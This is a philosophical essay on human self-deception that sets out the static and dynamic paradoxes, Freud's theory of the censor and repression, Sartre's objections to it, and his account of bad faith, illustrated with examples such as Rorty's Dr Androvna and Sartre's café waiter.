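# Can a system deceive itself? Self-deception, unified agency and the reliability of self-reports

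## What self-deception is and why it looks impossible

Self-deception is holding a false belief, despite evidence that would ordinarily correct it, because of something the believer wants, fears or feels. Self-deceivers still often behave as though they had some inkling of the truth. Philosophers agree on little beyond this description, which comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), and they dispute even which cases are typical.

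A good example is Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist whom the philosopher Amélie Rorty introduced in *The Deceptive Self* (1988). Androvna denies that she has cancer, but she also draws up her will and writes farewell letters. Few people could be better placed to recognise the signs, so ignorance is a poor explanation of her denial, and the letters suggest that she has recognised them.

A belief, as the term is used here, is a state of taking something to be true, and it normally shows in both what a person says and what she does. An intention is an aim that someone has settled on and acts to carry out. For example, a man who sets his alarm for six intends to get up at six, but merely longing to be an early riser is not yet an intention. An avowal is a sincere statement of what one believes, wants or intends. A self-report is any statement about one's own states, reasons or reasoning, sincere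 or not.

If Androvna sincerely says that she is well, she is making an avowal. People usually treat an avowal as excellent evidence of belief, but it isn't conclusive. Baghramian and Nicholson, in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*, report the philosopher Robert Audi's view that someone can sincerely affirm something without believing it. Androvna's words suggest that she believes she is well, but her will and letters suggest the opposite. It isn't obvious which of them shows what she believes, or whether both do.

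### The two paradoxes

In the standard case of deception, one person knows that some proposition *p* is false and deliberately gets another person to believe *p*. *Self-Deception* (Van Leeuwen, 2013) separates two requirements. The deceiver must believe the opposite of what she conveys, since someone who wholly believes her own words isn't deceiving anybody, and she must intend to cause a false belief.

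Most philosophers include intention in the definition of deception, and two examples from *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (Krstić, 2025) show why. In both, you mislead a friend without deceiving him. In the first, you do it by mistake, telling him that Sydney is the capital of Australia because you think it is. In the second, you do it by accident, when your thumb slips and you text him a sad face instead of a smiling one.

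We have good reasons to apply this model to a single person. The model separates self-deception from plain error, because on this model the person brought about the false belief on purpose. It also explains why others hold self-deceivers responsible. If Androvna talked herself into believing she is well, we can reproach her for it in a way we couldn't if a laboratory had sent her the wrong result.

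The trouble starts when the two requirements fall on the same person. Let *p* be the proposition that Androvna is free of cancer. The argument about her state of mind then runs:

1. A deceiver believes that *p* is false.
2. The person she deceives comes to believe that *p* is true.
3. At some point the two beliefs exist at the same time, as a liar's knowledge and her victim's mistake do.
4. In self-deception, deceiver and deceived are one person.
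5. So at some point Androvna believes that *p* is false and also believes that *p* is true.

The conclusion, called the dual-belief requirement, is that a self-deceiver holds both the true, unwelcome belief and the false, welcome one. The static paradox is that nobody seems able to hold both beliefs at once.

A separate argument concerns how she could ever get there:

1. A deceiver intends to cause a belief that she takes to be false.
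2. So Androvna intends to make herself believe that she is free of cancer, while taking this to be false.
3. People usually know what they intend.
4. Someone who knows that a person is trying to plant a false belief in her will not fall for the attempt.
5. So Androvna's attempt fails.

The dynamic paradox is that a plan to deceive oneself seems bound to fail because one knows of the plan. Deception requires secrecy, and it is hard to see how Androvna could keep the plan secret from herself.

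The arguments are not equally strict. Baghramian and Nicholson class the dynamic paradox as a psychological puzzle, which is easier to escape than a logical contradiction. One obvious possible weakness is the word "usually" in the step about knowing one's intentions, since a person can stop being aware of an intention while still carrying it out. Solving one paradox also doesn't automatically solve the other. A theorist can deny the intention and still say that Androvna holds both beliefs, or accept the intention and say that she never holds both at the same time. Philosophers have defended each position.

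### Contradictory beliefs and belief in a contradiction

It is easy to overstate the static paradox, because three quite different descriptions of Androvna sound alike:

- She believes that she is free of cancer, and she does not believe that she is free of cancer.
- She believes that she is free of cancer, and she believes that she is not free of cancer.
- She believes that she both is and is not free of cancer.

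The claim that someone believes *p* and does not believe *p* is a contradiction, so it is true of nobody, however confused. The claim that she believes *p* and also believes not-*p* is consistent. Her two beliefs conflict, but people's beliefs do so fairly often. The claim that she believes the single thought "*p* and not-*p*" goes further. Donald Davidson, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, separated these last two cases by distinguishing between "believing contradictory propositions and believing a contradiction".

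The last two descriptions differ in whether she ever puts her beliefs together, and people don't put together everything they believe. Suppose a teacher learns that his Thursday class has moved to Friday. He accepts a lunch invitation for Thursday, and in the same hour tells a student to bring her essay to Thursday's class. It is natural to say he believes both that the class has moved and that it hasn't. He hasn't put the two beliefs together, and would see the mistake if someone pointed it out. To show that his condition is impossible, a critic needs the extra premise that believing not-*p* rules out believing *p*. Some philosophers accept that premise, but it needs its own argument.

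So holding contradictory beliefs is strange but possible. This doesn't fully resolve the static paradox, because Androvna's case is harder to explain than the teacher's. His two beliefs stay separate because he isn't paying attention. On the traditional account, Androvna's belief that she has cancer drives her to believe that she doesn't. Her beliefs also directly contradict each other, on a subject she can hardly avoid thinking about.

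*User-Friendly Self-Deception* (Rorty, 1994) includes this closeness in its conditions for one variety of self-deception. The person believes *p*, and either also believes not-*p* or denies believing *p*. She recognises that *p* and not-*p* conflict but denies that her own beliefs do. She improvises an improbable way to reconcile them, and doesn't try to suspend judgement or find out which belief is wrong. Androvna, for example, might say that every sensible person keeps a will. It is hard to explain how her two beliefs can be connected closely enough for one to produce the other, yet separate enough that she never honestly compares them.

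### Lying, error, wishful thinking and wilful ignorance

Small changes to Androvna's case turn it into something else.

Suppose she knows that she is dying but tells her colleagues that she is fine so that they will keep referring patients to her. She is lying, and this raises no puzzle because the true belief and the false one are held by different people.

Suppose instead that a laboratory mixes up two samples and she believes the clean result it sends her. Her belief is false, but it is an honest error because she follows the evidence she has and is not influenced by what she would like to be true.

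Wishful thinking is closer to self-deception. Androvna, who has no symptoms and has taken no tests, feels sure that she will never get cancer because she so much wants this to be true. Her desire does produce the belief, but there is no strong evidence against it. Baghramian and Nicholson explain the difference using the Principle of Total Evidence, the rule that one should give most credence to the hypothesis best supported by all the available evidence. The wishful thinker believes something without supporting evidence, while the self-deceiver believes it, in their phrase, "in the teeth" of the evidence.

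In wilful ignorance, a person avoids evidence that might threaten a belief. Androvna, for example, cancels a scan so that nothing can disturb her belief that she is well. Van Leeuwen places this a step closer to self-deception than wishful thinking is, because she is avoiding the truth. But she doesn't yet have evidence that her belief is false. If she had the scan, saw the tumour and still believed she was well, she would be deceiving herself.

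Philosophers disagree about what separates self-deception from wishful thinking. Defenders of the traditional model say that the self-deceiver intends her false belief and the wishful thinker doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their opponents say the difference is that the self-deceiver has evidence against her belief. Some of them require that she recognise this evidence, and others only that she possess it. Evidence seems the more usable test, because an observer can often establish what Androvna has seen and what a specialist would conclude from it. It is much harder to find out whether she also intended to deceive herself, and neither her denial nor the letters show whether she did.

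### The sceptics

A minority of philosophers have accepted the paradoxes and concluded that self-deception does not exist. Paluch questioned whether the idea was coherent in 1967, and Mary Haight and David Kipp both attacked it in 1980. Kipp argued that no motive or strategy could keep a supposed self-deceiver from realising that her belief is false. Haight held that people who seem to deceive themselves are really deceiving others. On Haight's reading, Androvna knows that she is dying and is honest about it in her letters, but pretends otherwise to the people around her.

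Some patients are surely like that, but that reading best fits someone who drops the act when she is alone and when acting on it would harm her. Van Leeuwen describes a businesswoman whose firm is visibly failing. She is intelligent enough to see this, yet she insists that business is improving and takes out a loan because she expects profits soon. Her behavior is hard to explain as an act, since the loan would be a very expensive way to keep it up.

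Steffan Borge made a different sceptical argument in 2003. He argued that every attempt to remove the paradoxes gives up either the "self" or the "deception", and that what people call self-deception is a failure to understand their own emotions and how those emotions influence their lives.

Most philosophers disagree with the sceptics, chiefly because cases of self-deception are so common. People recognise the pattern in their friends and, looking back, in themselves, and stupidity, missing information and lying do not explain it well. The word also seems to describe a distinct kind of irrationality that would need a name even if "self-deception" turned out to be a poor one. The sceptics argue that self-deception must resemble deceiving another person, that one person alone cannot do this, and that self-deception therefore does not occur. Someone more confident in the cases than in this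 model can instead conclude that the model is wrong. Mele (1997) does this in *Real self-deception*, arguing that the comparison with deceiving others makes the subject needlessly puzzling.

Rorty conceded that the phenomena of self-deception "seem to evaporate" if the deceiver and the deceived must be strictly identical. But she thought no fact settles how strict this requirement should be, apart from what a good overall theory of the mind needs.

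### Four ways out

One way to explain how self-deception is possible is to divide the mind. A partition between the part that deceives and the part that is deceived keeps the two beliefs apart and hides the plan from the deceived part. Freud's censor, the function that in his early theory controls which impulses may become conscious, is one version of this idea, and there are several more modest ones. Krstić objects that one part of Androvna would then be deceiving another, which doesn't explain how she deceives herself.

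Another way is to spread the act over time. Krstić gives the example of someone who dreads a boring meeting, writes down the wrong time for it, and later trusts his own note and misses it. Here the partition is between periods of his life. He never holds both beliefs at once, and by the time the trick works he no longer has the plan in mind. This method clearly works, and explaining it requires no odd assumptions about the mind. But it is not much like Androvna's case, because her denial and her farewell letters belong to the same period of her life.

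One can also deny that self-deception has to be intentional. On this view, Androvna never planned anything. Her fear of the disease biases how she collects and weighs the evidence, much as a parent's hopes affect how they read a school report. The dynamic paradox then disappears, since there is no plan for her to discover. Van Leeuwen describes this view as widespread, and Mele's conditions for self-deception are its most developed form. The problem is that her false belief begins to look like a mistake, and misleading someone by mistake, as in the example about the capital of Australia, did not count as deception.

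The remaining solution is to deny that the self-deceiver holds both beliefs. Perhaps Androvna doesn't believe, even deep down, that she has cancer, and only has evidence that would convince her if she weighed it as she weighs a patient's. Or perhaps she does believe it, and only avows that she is well without believing that. Either answer removes the static paradox. The first is easy to combine with denying that self-deception is intentional, and Mele's theory does both.

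Which of the two beliefs we could stop attributing to the person depends a good deal on the example. Androvna may not mean her denial, but her letters are hard to explain unless at some level she believes that she is dying. (Her will is weaker evidence, since people make wills on a mere suspicion.) The reverse is true of the business woman. She may never have put the warning signs together, but it is hard to explain why she signed for the loan unless she really expects the profits.

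## Freud's censor and Sartre's objection to it

Sigmund Freud, the Viennese physician who founded psychoanalysis, was trying to explain why his patients had symptoms, dreams and gaps in memory that they couldn't account for, and he came to think that they were keeping something from themselves. He did not set out to solve either paradox, but his explanation divides the mind, so it also offers a way out of both. The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, in *Being and Nothingness* (1943), argued that this explanation only moves the problem. He was criticizing Freud's censor, but his argument could also undermine any theory that explains self-deception by putting a second agent inside the first.

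### Repression, resistance and the censor

Most of what people know is not on their minds at any given moment. You probably weren't thinking of your mother's first name just now, but you could have said it if asked. In *The Unconscious* (1915), Freud calls such knowledge latent and contrasts it with what a person has repressed. He writes that repressed processes would stand out "in the crudest contrast" to the rest of conscious life if they became conscious (quoted in LacanOnline's *Reading 'The Unconscious'*, 2010). A devoted son's wish for his father's death would be an example.

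Repression is the process that keeps such a wish out of consciousness. Freud's companion paper, which Bibliomania's *Repression (1915)* summarises, describes two stages. First the mind blocks any conscious expression of the impulse. Later it also blocks thoughts that have become linked with the impulse, so the son might forget an appointment with his father's doctor.

Repression doesn't destroy the wish, which goes on having effects. Freud's neatest illustration, in *A Note on the Unconscious in Psycho-Analysis* (1912), is post-hypnotic suggestion. A physician hypnotises a man and orders him to do something after he wakes. Later the idea of the action comes into the man's mind and he carries it out, but he doesn't remember the order. Freud concludes that the idea of the order was "active and unconscious at the same time".

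The historian of science Galison (2012) finds Freud's first mention of the censor in work on hysteria published in 1895. Freud observed there that the ideas his patients had pushed away were all distressing and likely to cause shame or self-reproach. In a later lecture, available as HackerNoon's *The Dream Censor*, he compared the gaps in a dream to the blank spaces that censors leave in a political newspaper.

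Bibliomania's *The Unconscious (1915)* presents the comparison as a procedure. A mental act begins as unconscious and then faces a test. An act that fails stays repressed, while one that passes becomes preconscious, which means that it can become conscious but isn't yet. Freud also supposed a second test between the preconscious and consciousness.

An impulse that fails the test may still get through in an altered form, as a dream or a symptom. Displacement, for example, moves the emphasis from an important thought to a trivial one connected with it. Freud describes this as purposeful. In Austria-Forum's *Dream Psychology*, he traces the obscurity of one of his own dreams to a "desire to conceal" the thoughts behind it.

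Analysts encounter repression as resistance. The analyst asks the patient to say whatever comes to mind, and the patient's associations stop when they should be getting close to the repressed material. In *The Ego and the Id* (1923), Freud reports that the patient is unaware of resisting. Even if his discomfort makes him suspect it, he can't say what the resistance is. Freud held that the force behind the resistance is the same one that created the repression and maintains it.

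That book also revised Freud's model of the mind. The id contains the drives and what a person has repressed, the ego deals with the outside world, and the superego is roughly the conscience. Sartre combines this later model with the earlier censor, and he uses the word "censor" more broadly than Freud did. In his course notes, *Jean-Paul Sartre’s Being and Nothingness*, Spade (1996) points out that Freud spoke of censorship mainly in connection with dreams and used "repression" as his general term. This difference does not much affect Sartre's question, which is about whatever does the selecting.

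### A lie without a liar

Sartre describes a man who steals a book from a stall. He thinks he took it because it was rare or because it interested him. On a psychoanalytic reading, he was punishing himself, and his need for punishment comes from an Oedipus complex, the child's desire for one parent and rivalry with the other. The thief is aware of his impulse to steal but not of what it means.

The thief is unconscious of both his real motive and the censor's work in hiding it, so neither paradox arises. Freud divides one person into a deceiver and a deceived. Sartre calls the result "a lie without a liar", because the thief has been misled but has lied to nobody, including himself.

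Sartre objects that, on Freud's account, the thief can learn his own motive only as he might learn a stranger's, by forming hypotheses with an analyst's help and seeing how many facts they explain. This objection is weak by itself, because people learn that they snore or flirt in roughly this way, and nobody concludes that the snoring or flirting isn't theirs. Sartre's more serious objection concerns the censor.

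### The argument against the censor

Sartre's argument runs through several pages and can be set out as follows:

1. As the analyst nears the truth, the patient resists. He refuses to speak, gives fantastic accounts of his dreams, or abandons the treatment.
2. The ego, the repressed complex or the censor must be doing the resisting.
3. The ego is not. It consists of what is conscious, so it is no better placed than the analyst to know what the symptoms mean, and it chose the treatment in the first place.
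4. The complex is not. It is trying to reach consciousness, which makes it the analyst's ally.
5. So the censor is doing the resisting.
6. The censor lets hunger, thirst and lawful sexual impulses through while stopping others, and it reacts when the analyst's questions come close. To do this, it must know what it is repressing.
7. All knowing is consciousness of knowing.
8. So the censor is conscious of the forbidden impulse, and is so precisely in order not to be conscious of it.
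9. The censor is therefore in bad faith, and Freud has explained nothing.

Bad faith is Sartre's name for lying to oneself within a single, undivided consciousness. When he says the censor is conscious of its work, he means pre-reflective consciousness, the awareness one has of one's own activity without making it an object of attention.

Sartre concludes too quickly that the censor is in bad faith. He compares the censor to a border post with customs and passport control. A customs officer who confiscates a banned book knows about the book and is keeping it from the public, not from himself. In the same way, the censor could know about the forbidden impulse and hide it from the patient. It would be deceiving itself only if it and the patient were one consciousness, which Freud denies when he partitions the mind.

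Sartre can answer with a dilemma. If the censor and the patient share one consciousness, the original paradox returns. If they don't, a second conscious mind inside the patient is lying to him, and Krstić's objection to a divided mind applies. I think this is a better argument than the one Sartre published, and Freud can't easily accept that the patient has a second conscious mind.

Silveira (2016), in *Má-fé e inconsciente* ("Bad faith and the unconscious"), notes that Freud had already rejected the idea of an unconscious consciousness in 1915, on three grounds. A consciousness that its owner knows nothing about lacks the most important feature of consciousness. Unconscious processes are so independent of one another that accepting a second consciousness might mean accepting an unlimited number. They also work so differently from conscious thought that "consciousness" is the wrong word for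 them. Freud therefore needs a censor that selects without being conscious at all, and he has to deny that all knowing is consciousness of knowing.

### Whether Sartre misread Freud

Freud's defenders usually start by disputing Sartre's claim that the ego can't be what resists. Sartre takes the ego to be the sum of what is conscious, but in his later work Freud does not. In *The Ego and the Id* (1923), Freud reasons that the resistance clearly comes from the patient's ego and that the patient is unaware of it, so part of the ego must itself be unconscious. In *The Anatomy of the Mental Personality* (1933), he writes that large portions of the ego and superego are normally unconscious. Spade collects several passages in which the ego, or the superego acting through it, carries out the repression. On Freud's mature view, then, the ego can resist a treatment that it also chose.

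Silveira adds that in 1926 Freud distinguished five forms of resistance. Three belong to the ego: repression itself, the patient's hostile or erotic feelings towards the analyst, and the advantages of staying ill. The fourth comes from the id's tendency to repeat old patterns, and the fifth from the superego's guilt and need for punishment. This variety of sources also undermines Sartre's claim that the repressed side of the mind is simply the analyst's ally.

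Sartre asks whether the patient might be avoiding the analyst's revelations while pretending to himself that he wants to be cured, and treats the answer as obviously no. Silveira replies that Freud would say yes. Some patients get worse when the treatment is going well, and Freud came to explain this by a guilt that they feel only as illness.

Silveira is right about the texts, and anyone using Sartre's argument against Freud should drop the claim that the ego cannot resist. But the correction doesn't answer Sartre's objection. Even if an unconscious part of the ego does the censoring, that part still has to tell a forbidden impulse from a permitted one and react as the analyst gets closer, so Sartre can ask his question about it instead.

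Freud's later theory makes the partition harder to defend. In a passage that Spade translates, Freud calls the ego "just the organized part of the Id" and warns against picturing them as two different camps. In the Library of Congress's excerpt from *The Ego and the Id*, he says that the repressed can communicate with the ego through the id. This is probably a more realistic picture of a mind, but it makes the parts less separate and therefore less like a liar and a victim.

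### Sorting without knowing

Sartre's objection therefore depends almost entirely on whether the censor could select without being conscious of selecting. He gives little argument that it could not. He asks how there could be knowledge that is ignorant of itself, and refines the philosopher Alain's saying that to know is to know that one knows.

Many things sort without knowing anything, such as a coin machine that separates pounds from pennies by size and weight. Sorting by meaning doesn't always need awareness either. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", and most don't know they are following a rule about adjective order. They are aware of speaking, which is all that Sartre's pre-reflective consciousness strictly requires. But the censor in his argument must be aware of the basis on which it selects, and the speakers are not aware of theirs. Sartre moves from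 treating two things differently to knowing the difference, and then to being conscious of knowing it, but neither step follows automatically.

The post-hypnotic case also poses a difficulty for Sartre. The man acts on an order that he can't report, so an idea can guide what someone does without his being conscious of it. But carrying out one order is much simpler than censoring ideas, so the case isn't decisive.

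Du Plessis (2022), in *A Philosophical Analysis of Sartre’s Critique of Freud’s Depth-psychological Account of Self-Deception*, appeals to broader psychological research which finds that thoughts, feelings and motives operate outside awareness. If those findings hold, it is false that all knowing is consciousness of knowing. But they don't show that anything in the mind does what Freud's censor does, and Du Plessis moves rather quickly from the findings to the censor.

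Sartre anticipated this reply. He says that the censor must be aware of its choices once we give up metaphors of repression as a collision of blind forces. Freud did use such metaphors. In *Dream Psychology*, he compares the censor between two mental systems to the bending of light as it enters a new medium, which happens without anything choosing the light's direction.

Refraction is too simple a model, though, because glass bends light by a fixed rule, while patients avoid a subject in many different ways. If a woman has repressed her hatred of her sister, a filter that blocked the word "sister" wouldn't stop an analyst from approaching the subject by asking about the lake where the family spent its summers. Nor would the filter explain why she fell silent in one session, recounted a wild dream in the next and missed the third. These responses have nothing in common except that each keeps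 her sister out of the discussion. When such different means all serve one end, it is natural to think that something is pursuing that end.

A filter that responds to discomfort explains her behaviour better. Suppose that thoughts linked to the hatred carry some of its anxiety, with closer links carrying more, and that her attention moves away from whatever raises her anxiety. The lake makes her slightly uneasy, so she starts talking about the weather. A direct question about her sister is much worse, and she goes silent. By Friday the thought of the consulting room is enough to keep her at home. Nothing in her needs to know what she is avoiding, just as someone can get out of a smoke-filled room without knowing the way out, by moving to wherever the air stings less.

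Silveira attributes a similar view to Freud. On her reading, a mechanism that steers towards pleasure and away from unpleasure regulates the process automatically, but ideas are connected by their meaning rather than by chance collisions. She also rejects Sartre's assumption that the censor has to compare the analyst's hypothesis with the truth. Freud thought that telling a patient the right interpretation doesn't lift the repression. The patient then has two records of the same idea, a conscious memory of what the analyst said and the old unconscious trace, and the obstacle between them remains.

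Avoidance driven by discomfort can explain silence, changes of subject and missed appointments. It less easily explains a patient who, without any conscious intention, invents a dream tailored to mislead a particular analyst. The patient would have to understand what the analyst was looking for and how he would interpret the dream. If patients regularly did this, Sartre would have good evidence that something in them understands the situation. But he mentions only "fantastic accounts" of dreams, which an anxious person could produce without thinking about the analyst's theories.

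Jonathan Webber, whom Du Plessis quotes, states Sartre's objection without the premise about all knowing. He reads Freud as dividing mental items into rational ones, which are all accessible to consciousness, and mechanical ones, some of which are not. On this reading, self-deception fits neither category. It is intelligent, so it can't be merely mechanical, but the person can't state it or reason from it, so it can't be rational in this sense either.

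This is a strong objection if Freud divided the mind that way, but on Silveira's reading he did not. He placed the censor in the preconscious, where thinking is orderly, as it is in conscious thought, but the censor does not become conscious as easily as a forgotten name does. *The Interpretation of Dreams* (1900) likewise describes the censorship as an obstacle set up in the preconscious. So Freud's theory had a place for something organised and hard to bring to consciousness. It is less clear whether he was entitled to it, because placing the censor in the preconscious doesn't explain how it works. The discomfort model at least begins to explain this.

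### How a drive could disguise itself

Sartre's second argument is about the drive that gets past the censor. Freud says that a repressed drive gets through by disguising itself in symbolic form. Sartre replies that the drive could do this only if it was conscious of being repressed, was conscious that it was repressed because of what it is, and had a project of disguise. A smuggler who didn't know that his goods were illegal would have no reason to hide them in a loaf of bread. If the drive has no such awareness, Sartre says, Freud is left with a "magic unity" between the drive and its symbol, like the supposed link between a bewitched person and a wax doll.

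The argument works against Freud's more theatrical language, but a disguise doesn't always need a designer. Moths came to look like bark because birds ate the ones that were easier to see. A repressed wish could become disguised in a similar way. The wish stirs up many associated thoughts, the censor stops the ones that closely resemble it, and a few remote ones get through. What reaches consciousness will then look like a careful disguise, although the drive only kept pushing.

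Freud sometimes describes the process in much this way. In a 1933 lecture that Spade translates, Freud says that a dream is usually a compromise between a power that wants to express something and another that struggles against it. As a result, the content comes out toned down and hard to recognise, though neither power has to intend this.

Sartre also asks why the symbol gives pleasure or anguish, as Freud says it does. He thinks the person must dimly understand that the symbol stands for something both desired and forbidden. Yet the smell of floor polish can cheer someone up because her grandmother's house smelled of it, even if she has no idea why she feels better. Associations seem able to produce feelings without the person understanding the connection. This explains simple cases well enough. An elaborate symbol that matched a wish in many details would be harder to explain, but it would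 also be hard to show that the analyst hadn't read the match into the dream.

Silveira argues more boldly that Freud never hid the role of purposes in unconscious thought. In Freud's account, a wish sets a goal, and ideas of the goal guide the associations that follow. If she is right, Freud is openly claiming that something can be directed at a goal without being conscious of it, rather than appealing to magic. Sartre's only general reason for calling this impossible is his claim that all knowing is consciousness of knowing.

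### The regress of inner agents

Sartre's complaint that the problem has only moved can be stated without Freud. Suppose a theorist says that Androvna hides her cancer from herself because a part of her does the hiding. If that part works by hiding the truth from itself, the same explanation requires a further part inside it. Either this regress never ends, or the theorist leaves some part's self-deception unexplained, which is no better than leaving Androvna's unexplained. In general, a theory can't explain a divided agent by positing a part with the same abilities as the agent.

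Sartre's objection doesn't rule out every explanation of self-deception in terms of a system's parts. For example, a company's directors might believe it is doing well when it is failing, because each clerk who compiles a report leaves out one or two bad figures to suit a manager who dislikes bad news. No clerk knows the company's overall position, and no individual deceives himself, but the company as a whole has kept the truth from its own directors. The explanation works because what each clerk does is much simpler than the self-deception it explains.

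The regress arises only if the censor must itself be self-deceived. A censor that merely turns attention away from discomfort avoids it. So does a fully intelligent censor that is honest with itself, but then one agent is lying to another. Donald Davidson later defended a division of the mind partly inspired by Freud, and he had to find parts that were neither too clever nor too simple.

Another possibility is to give up the censor and keep the unconscious. Sartre's own evidence points in this direction. He cites the Viennese psychiatrist Wilhelm Stekel, who described women who had become frigid after marital infidelity. Some husbands told Stekel they had seen signs of pleasure, which the women fiercely denied. Some of the women told him that they deliberately thought about other things during sex, such as the household accounts. Sartre concludes that these women were hiding something they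 must have noticed, and that no buried complex was involved. The reports are weak evidence, since a husband can't reliably tell what his wife feels and outward signs of arousal don't prove enjoyment. But they illustrate how someone could keep something from herself just by regularly turning her attention elsewhere.

Morag (2023), in *Sartre's bad faith, the Freudian unconscious, and a case of #METOO*, explains the unconscious in terms of inattention. She accepts Sartre's criticism of the censor, which she calls a homunculus, a little person inside us who locks forbidden feelings in or lets them out in disguise. She also gives up the picture of the unconscious as a secret room where such feelings are kept. She replaces it with "associative patterns of inattention", which combine Sartre's bad faith with what Freud called primary processes, in which one idea leads to another by association.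 On her account, no censor is needed, because a person's associations repeatedly lead their attention away from certain things.

Morag's account avoids the regress because it has no inner agent to start one. But it can't replace Sartre's account of self-deception, because Morag's includes bad faith as one of its two ingredients. If it is a mystery how a single consciousness can turn away from something without noticing what it is turning away from, it remains a mystery on Morag's account.

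Sartre faces the same question, since he rejects the partition of the mind but still holds that people deceive themselves. Du Plessis quotes the psychologist Harold Sackeim, who called Sartre's solution "quite Freudian". Sartre has to say that people are aware of the truth without explicitly knowing it, and Sackeim saw little difference between this kind of awareness and an unconscious idea.

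## Sartre's account of bad faith in an undivided consciousness

Sartre rejected the censor and explained self-deception within a single consciousness that is aware of everything it does. On his account, self-deceivers never quite believe what they tell themselves. They accept weak evidence because they have settled beforehand that it is enough.

### Awareness without attention

Suppose you are counting the cigarettes in a case. Your attention is on the cigarettes, and you discover that there are twelve. You aren't thinking about yourself or about counting. But if someone asks what you are doing, you will say at once that you are counting. Sartre concludes that you were aware of counting all along. He calls this awareness pre-reflective consciousness and thinks it accompanies every conscious act. Reflection, in which you turn your attention to your own activity, is a separate act that may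 never happen.

Sartre also argues more generally that a conscious act must be aware of itself without the help of another act. Suppose a perception were conscious only because a second mental act took it as its object. The second act would either be unconscious, which he finds absurd, or need a third act to make it conscious, and so on without end.

*'A Perpetually Disintegrating Synthesis'* (Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff, 2026) distinguishes this awareness from introspection and from self-monitoring, such as watching your own fingers as you type. Someone running for a tram does neither. He is aware of a tram he has to catch, and of himself only through the way the tram matters to him. Similarly, people often discover they are thirsty by finding a glass of water attractive.

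The cigarette example shows less than Sartre needs. You might answer so quickly because you can look back at what you were just doing, not because you were aware of it throughout. Sartre also mentions that children who can add often can't explain how they did it, so awareness of what you are doing needn't include awareness of how you do it. It may not include awareness of why, either. Dr Androvna could be aware that she changes the subject whenever a colleague mentions her health, without being aware of her purpose in doing so.

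### A lie that the liar can see

An ordinary liar needs to hide her intention from the other person, but not from herself. In bad faith the deceiver and the deceived are the same person, and Sartre states the static paradox in a strong form: as deceiver, I must know the truth "very exactly in order to conceal it more carefully". He also says that bad faith is a single project, so it cannot be a trick that an earlier self plays on a later one, as when the man writes down the wrong time for a meeting.

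Pre-reflective consciousness makes the dynamic paradox worse. If every conscious act is aware of itself, anyone who lies to himself is aware of lying, and the lie "collapses beneath my look". Sartre therefore can't reply that the person stops being aware of the plan while carrying it out.

*Not to Know What One Knows* reports that North American philosophers agree in criticizing Sartre for distinguishing too sharply between lying to others and lying to oneself. He admits that liars sometimes half persuade themselves, but he dismisses such cases as degenerate forms of the lie. If a salesman exaggerates the same product forty times and half believes his pitch by the end, there is less and less of a lie for him to recognize. It is odd that Sartre dismisses such cases, because his own solution also relies on half-persuasion.

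### Facticity and transcendence

That solution starts from two aspects of a person. Her facticity is the given facts about her, such as her body, past and position in society. Her transcendence is her freedom to go beyond those facts. A woman who failed her law exams can't change the failure, but she can choose whether to give up on law or try again.

Sartre sums this up in a notorious formula, that a human being is what it is not and is not what it is. Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff make the formula consistent by separating the properties someone has from those that define her. A student is partly defined by a degree she doesn't yet have. A waiter has everything it takes to be a waiter, but the job doesn't settle who he is. (He isn't a diplomat either, but only in the plain sense that he lacks the training and the post.)

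People ought to be able to acknowledge both aspects of themselves, but in bad faith they slide from one to the other, depending on which is more comfortable. Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff describe several ways of doing this. Jones ends a relationship by WhatsApp and explains that he is just a coward, as if his nature had caused him to send the message. Mathieu, in Sartre's novel *The Age of Reason*, makes the opposite mistake. When his lover becomes pregnant, he still thinks he can keep his freedom without being bound by what has happened. Brown, who is in charge of hiring at a company, regards herself as a champion of diversity but hires the white candidate every time, and always has reasons. She treats her aspiration as a fact about herself and explains away her record. Her case is the closest to ordinary self-deception, because she holds a plainly false belief despite plenty of evidence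 against it.

### The hand, the waiter and the confession

Sartre's best-known example is a woman on a first date with a man. She knows what he hopes for and that she will have to decide sooner or later, but she doesn't want to decide yet. When he says he finds her attractive, she takes it as only a polite remark. Then he takes her hand. Leaving it there would be a kind of consent, but pulling it away would spoil the evening. She leaves her hand lying in his like an object, but doesn't notice that she is doing so because she is talking about life in lofty terms.

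She uses both aspects of a person. She takes his compliments only as what they are at this instant and ignores where they are leading. She enjoys his desire, but only as something that has risen above desire and become respect. She also treats her body as a thing that events happen to, and herself as all intellect. Each of these thoughts contains some truth, since his respect may be real and she is more than her body. So she doesn't have to tell herself an outright falsehood, but only to switch from one truth to another when the first becomes awkward.

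It is less clear that she ends up deceived. Sartre says that she doesn't quite know what she wants, and someone who doesn't know what she wants may reasonably put off deciding. He also states her thoughts as a novelist states a character's, but a man at the table who interpreted her behaviour this way could be badly wrong about her.

Sartre describes a café waiter whose movements are a little too quick and too eager. He says the man is playing at being a waiter, which is what the public wants, just as it wants a grocer to be nothing but a grocer. But the man can't be a waiter in the way that an inkwell is an inkwell. He gets up at five as if he had no choice, although he could stay in bed and lose his job.

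Webber (2020), in *Sociality, Seriousness, and Cynicism*, takes Sartre's waiter to be in bad faith because he treats habits he could change as parts of a fixed nature. This may be right, but Sartre also says that the waiter is amusing himself, and a man who knows he is playing a part isn't deceived about it. Webber also notes that people can play along with what others expect of them without sharing the view of human nature behind it. The waiter is therefore a doubtful example of self-deception, though he illustrates well the claim that a person is more than any role.

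The remaining example is a man who has had affairs with other men and feels intolerable guilt about them. He admits each affair but refuses to call himself a homosexual, and always has some special explanation. A friend loses patience and demands that he admit what he is. Sartre thinks both men are in bad faith.

The man is right that his past doesn't settle what he is or will be, but he wrongly concludes "I am simply not that", in the way a table is not an inkwell. His friend wants him to accept a label as if he were a thing, and hints that confessing will improve the friend's opinion of him, because a man who confesses has already risen above what he confesses. People can also do this in private. Someone who admits to himself that he is evil takes on the more pleasant role of clear-sighted judge of an evil man.

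A report is sincere in the ordinary sense if it matches what the speaker believes. Sartre uses "sincerity" for the more ambitious aim of being exactly what one is, which he thinks is impossible. He accepts that someone can sincerely confess to a past pleasure or intention. He objects to claims about what one is, such as "I am a coward", rather than reports of past events, such as "I was frightened on Tuesday and went home". If he is right, describing one's own character in frank and unflattering terms is no sign that one has escaped self-deception.

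### The faith in bad faith

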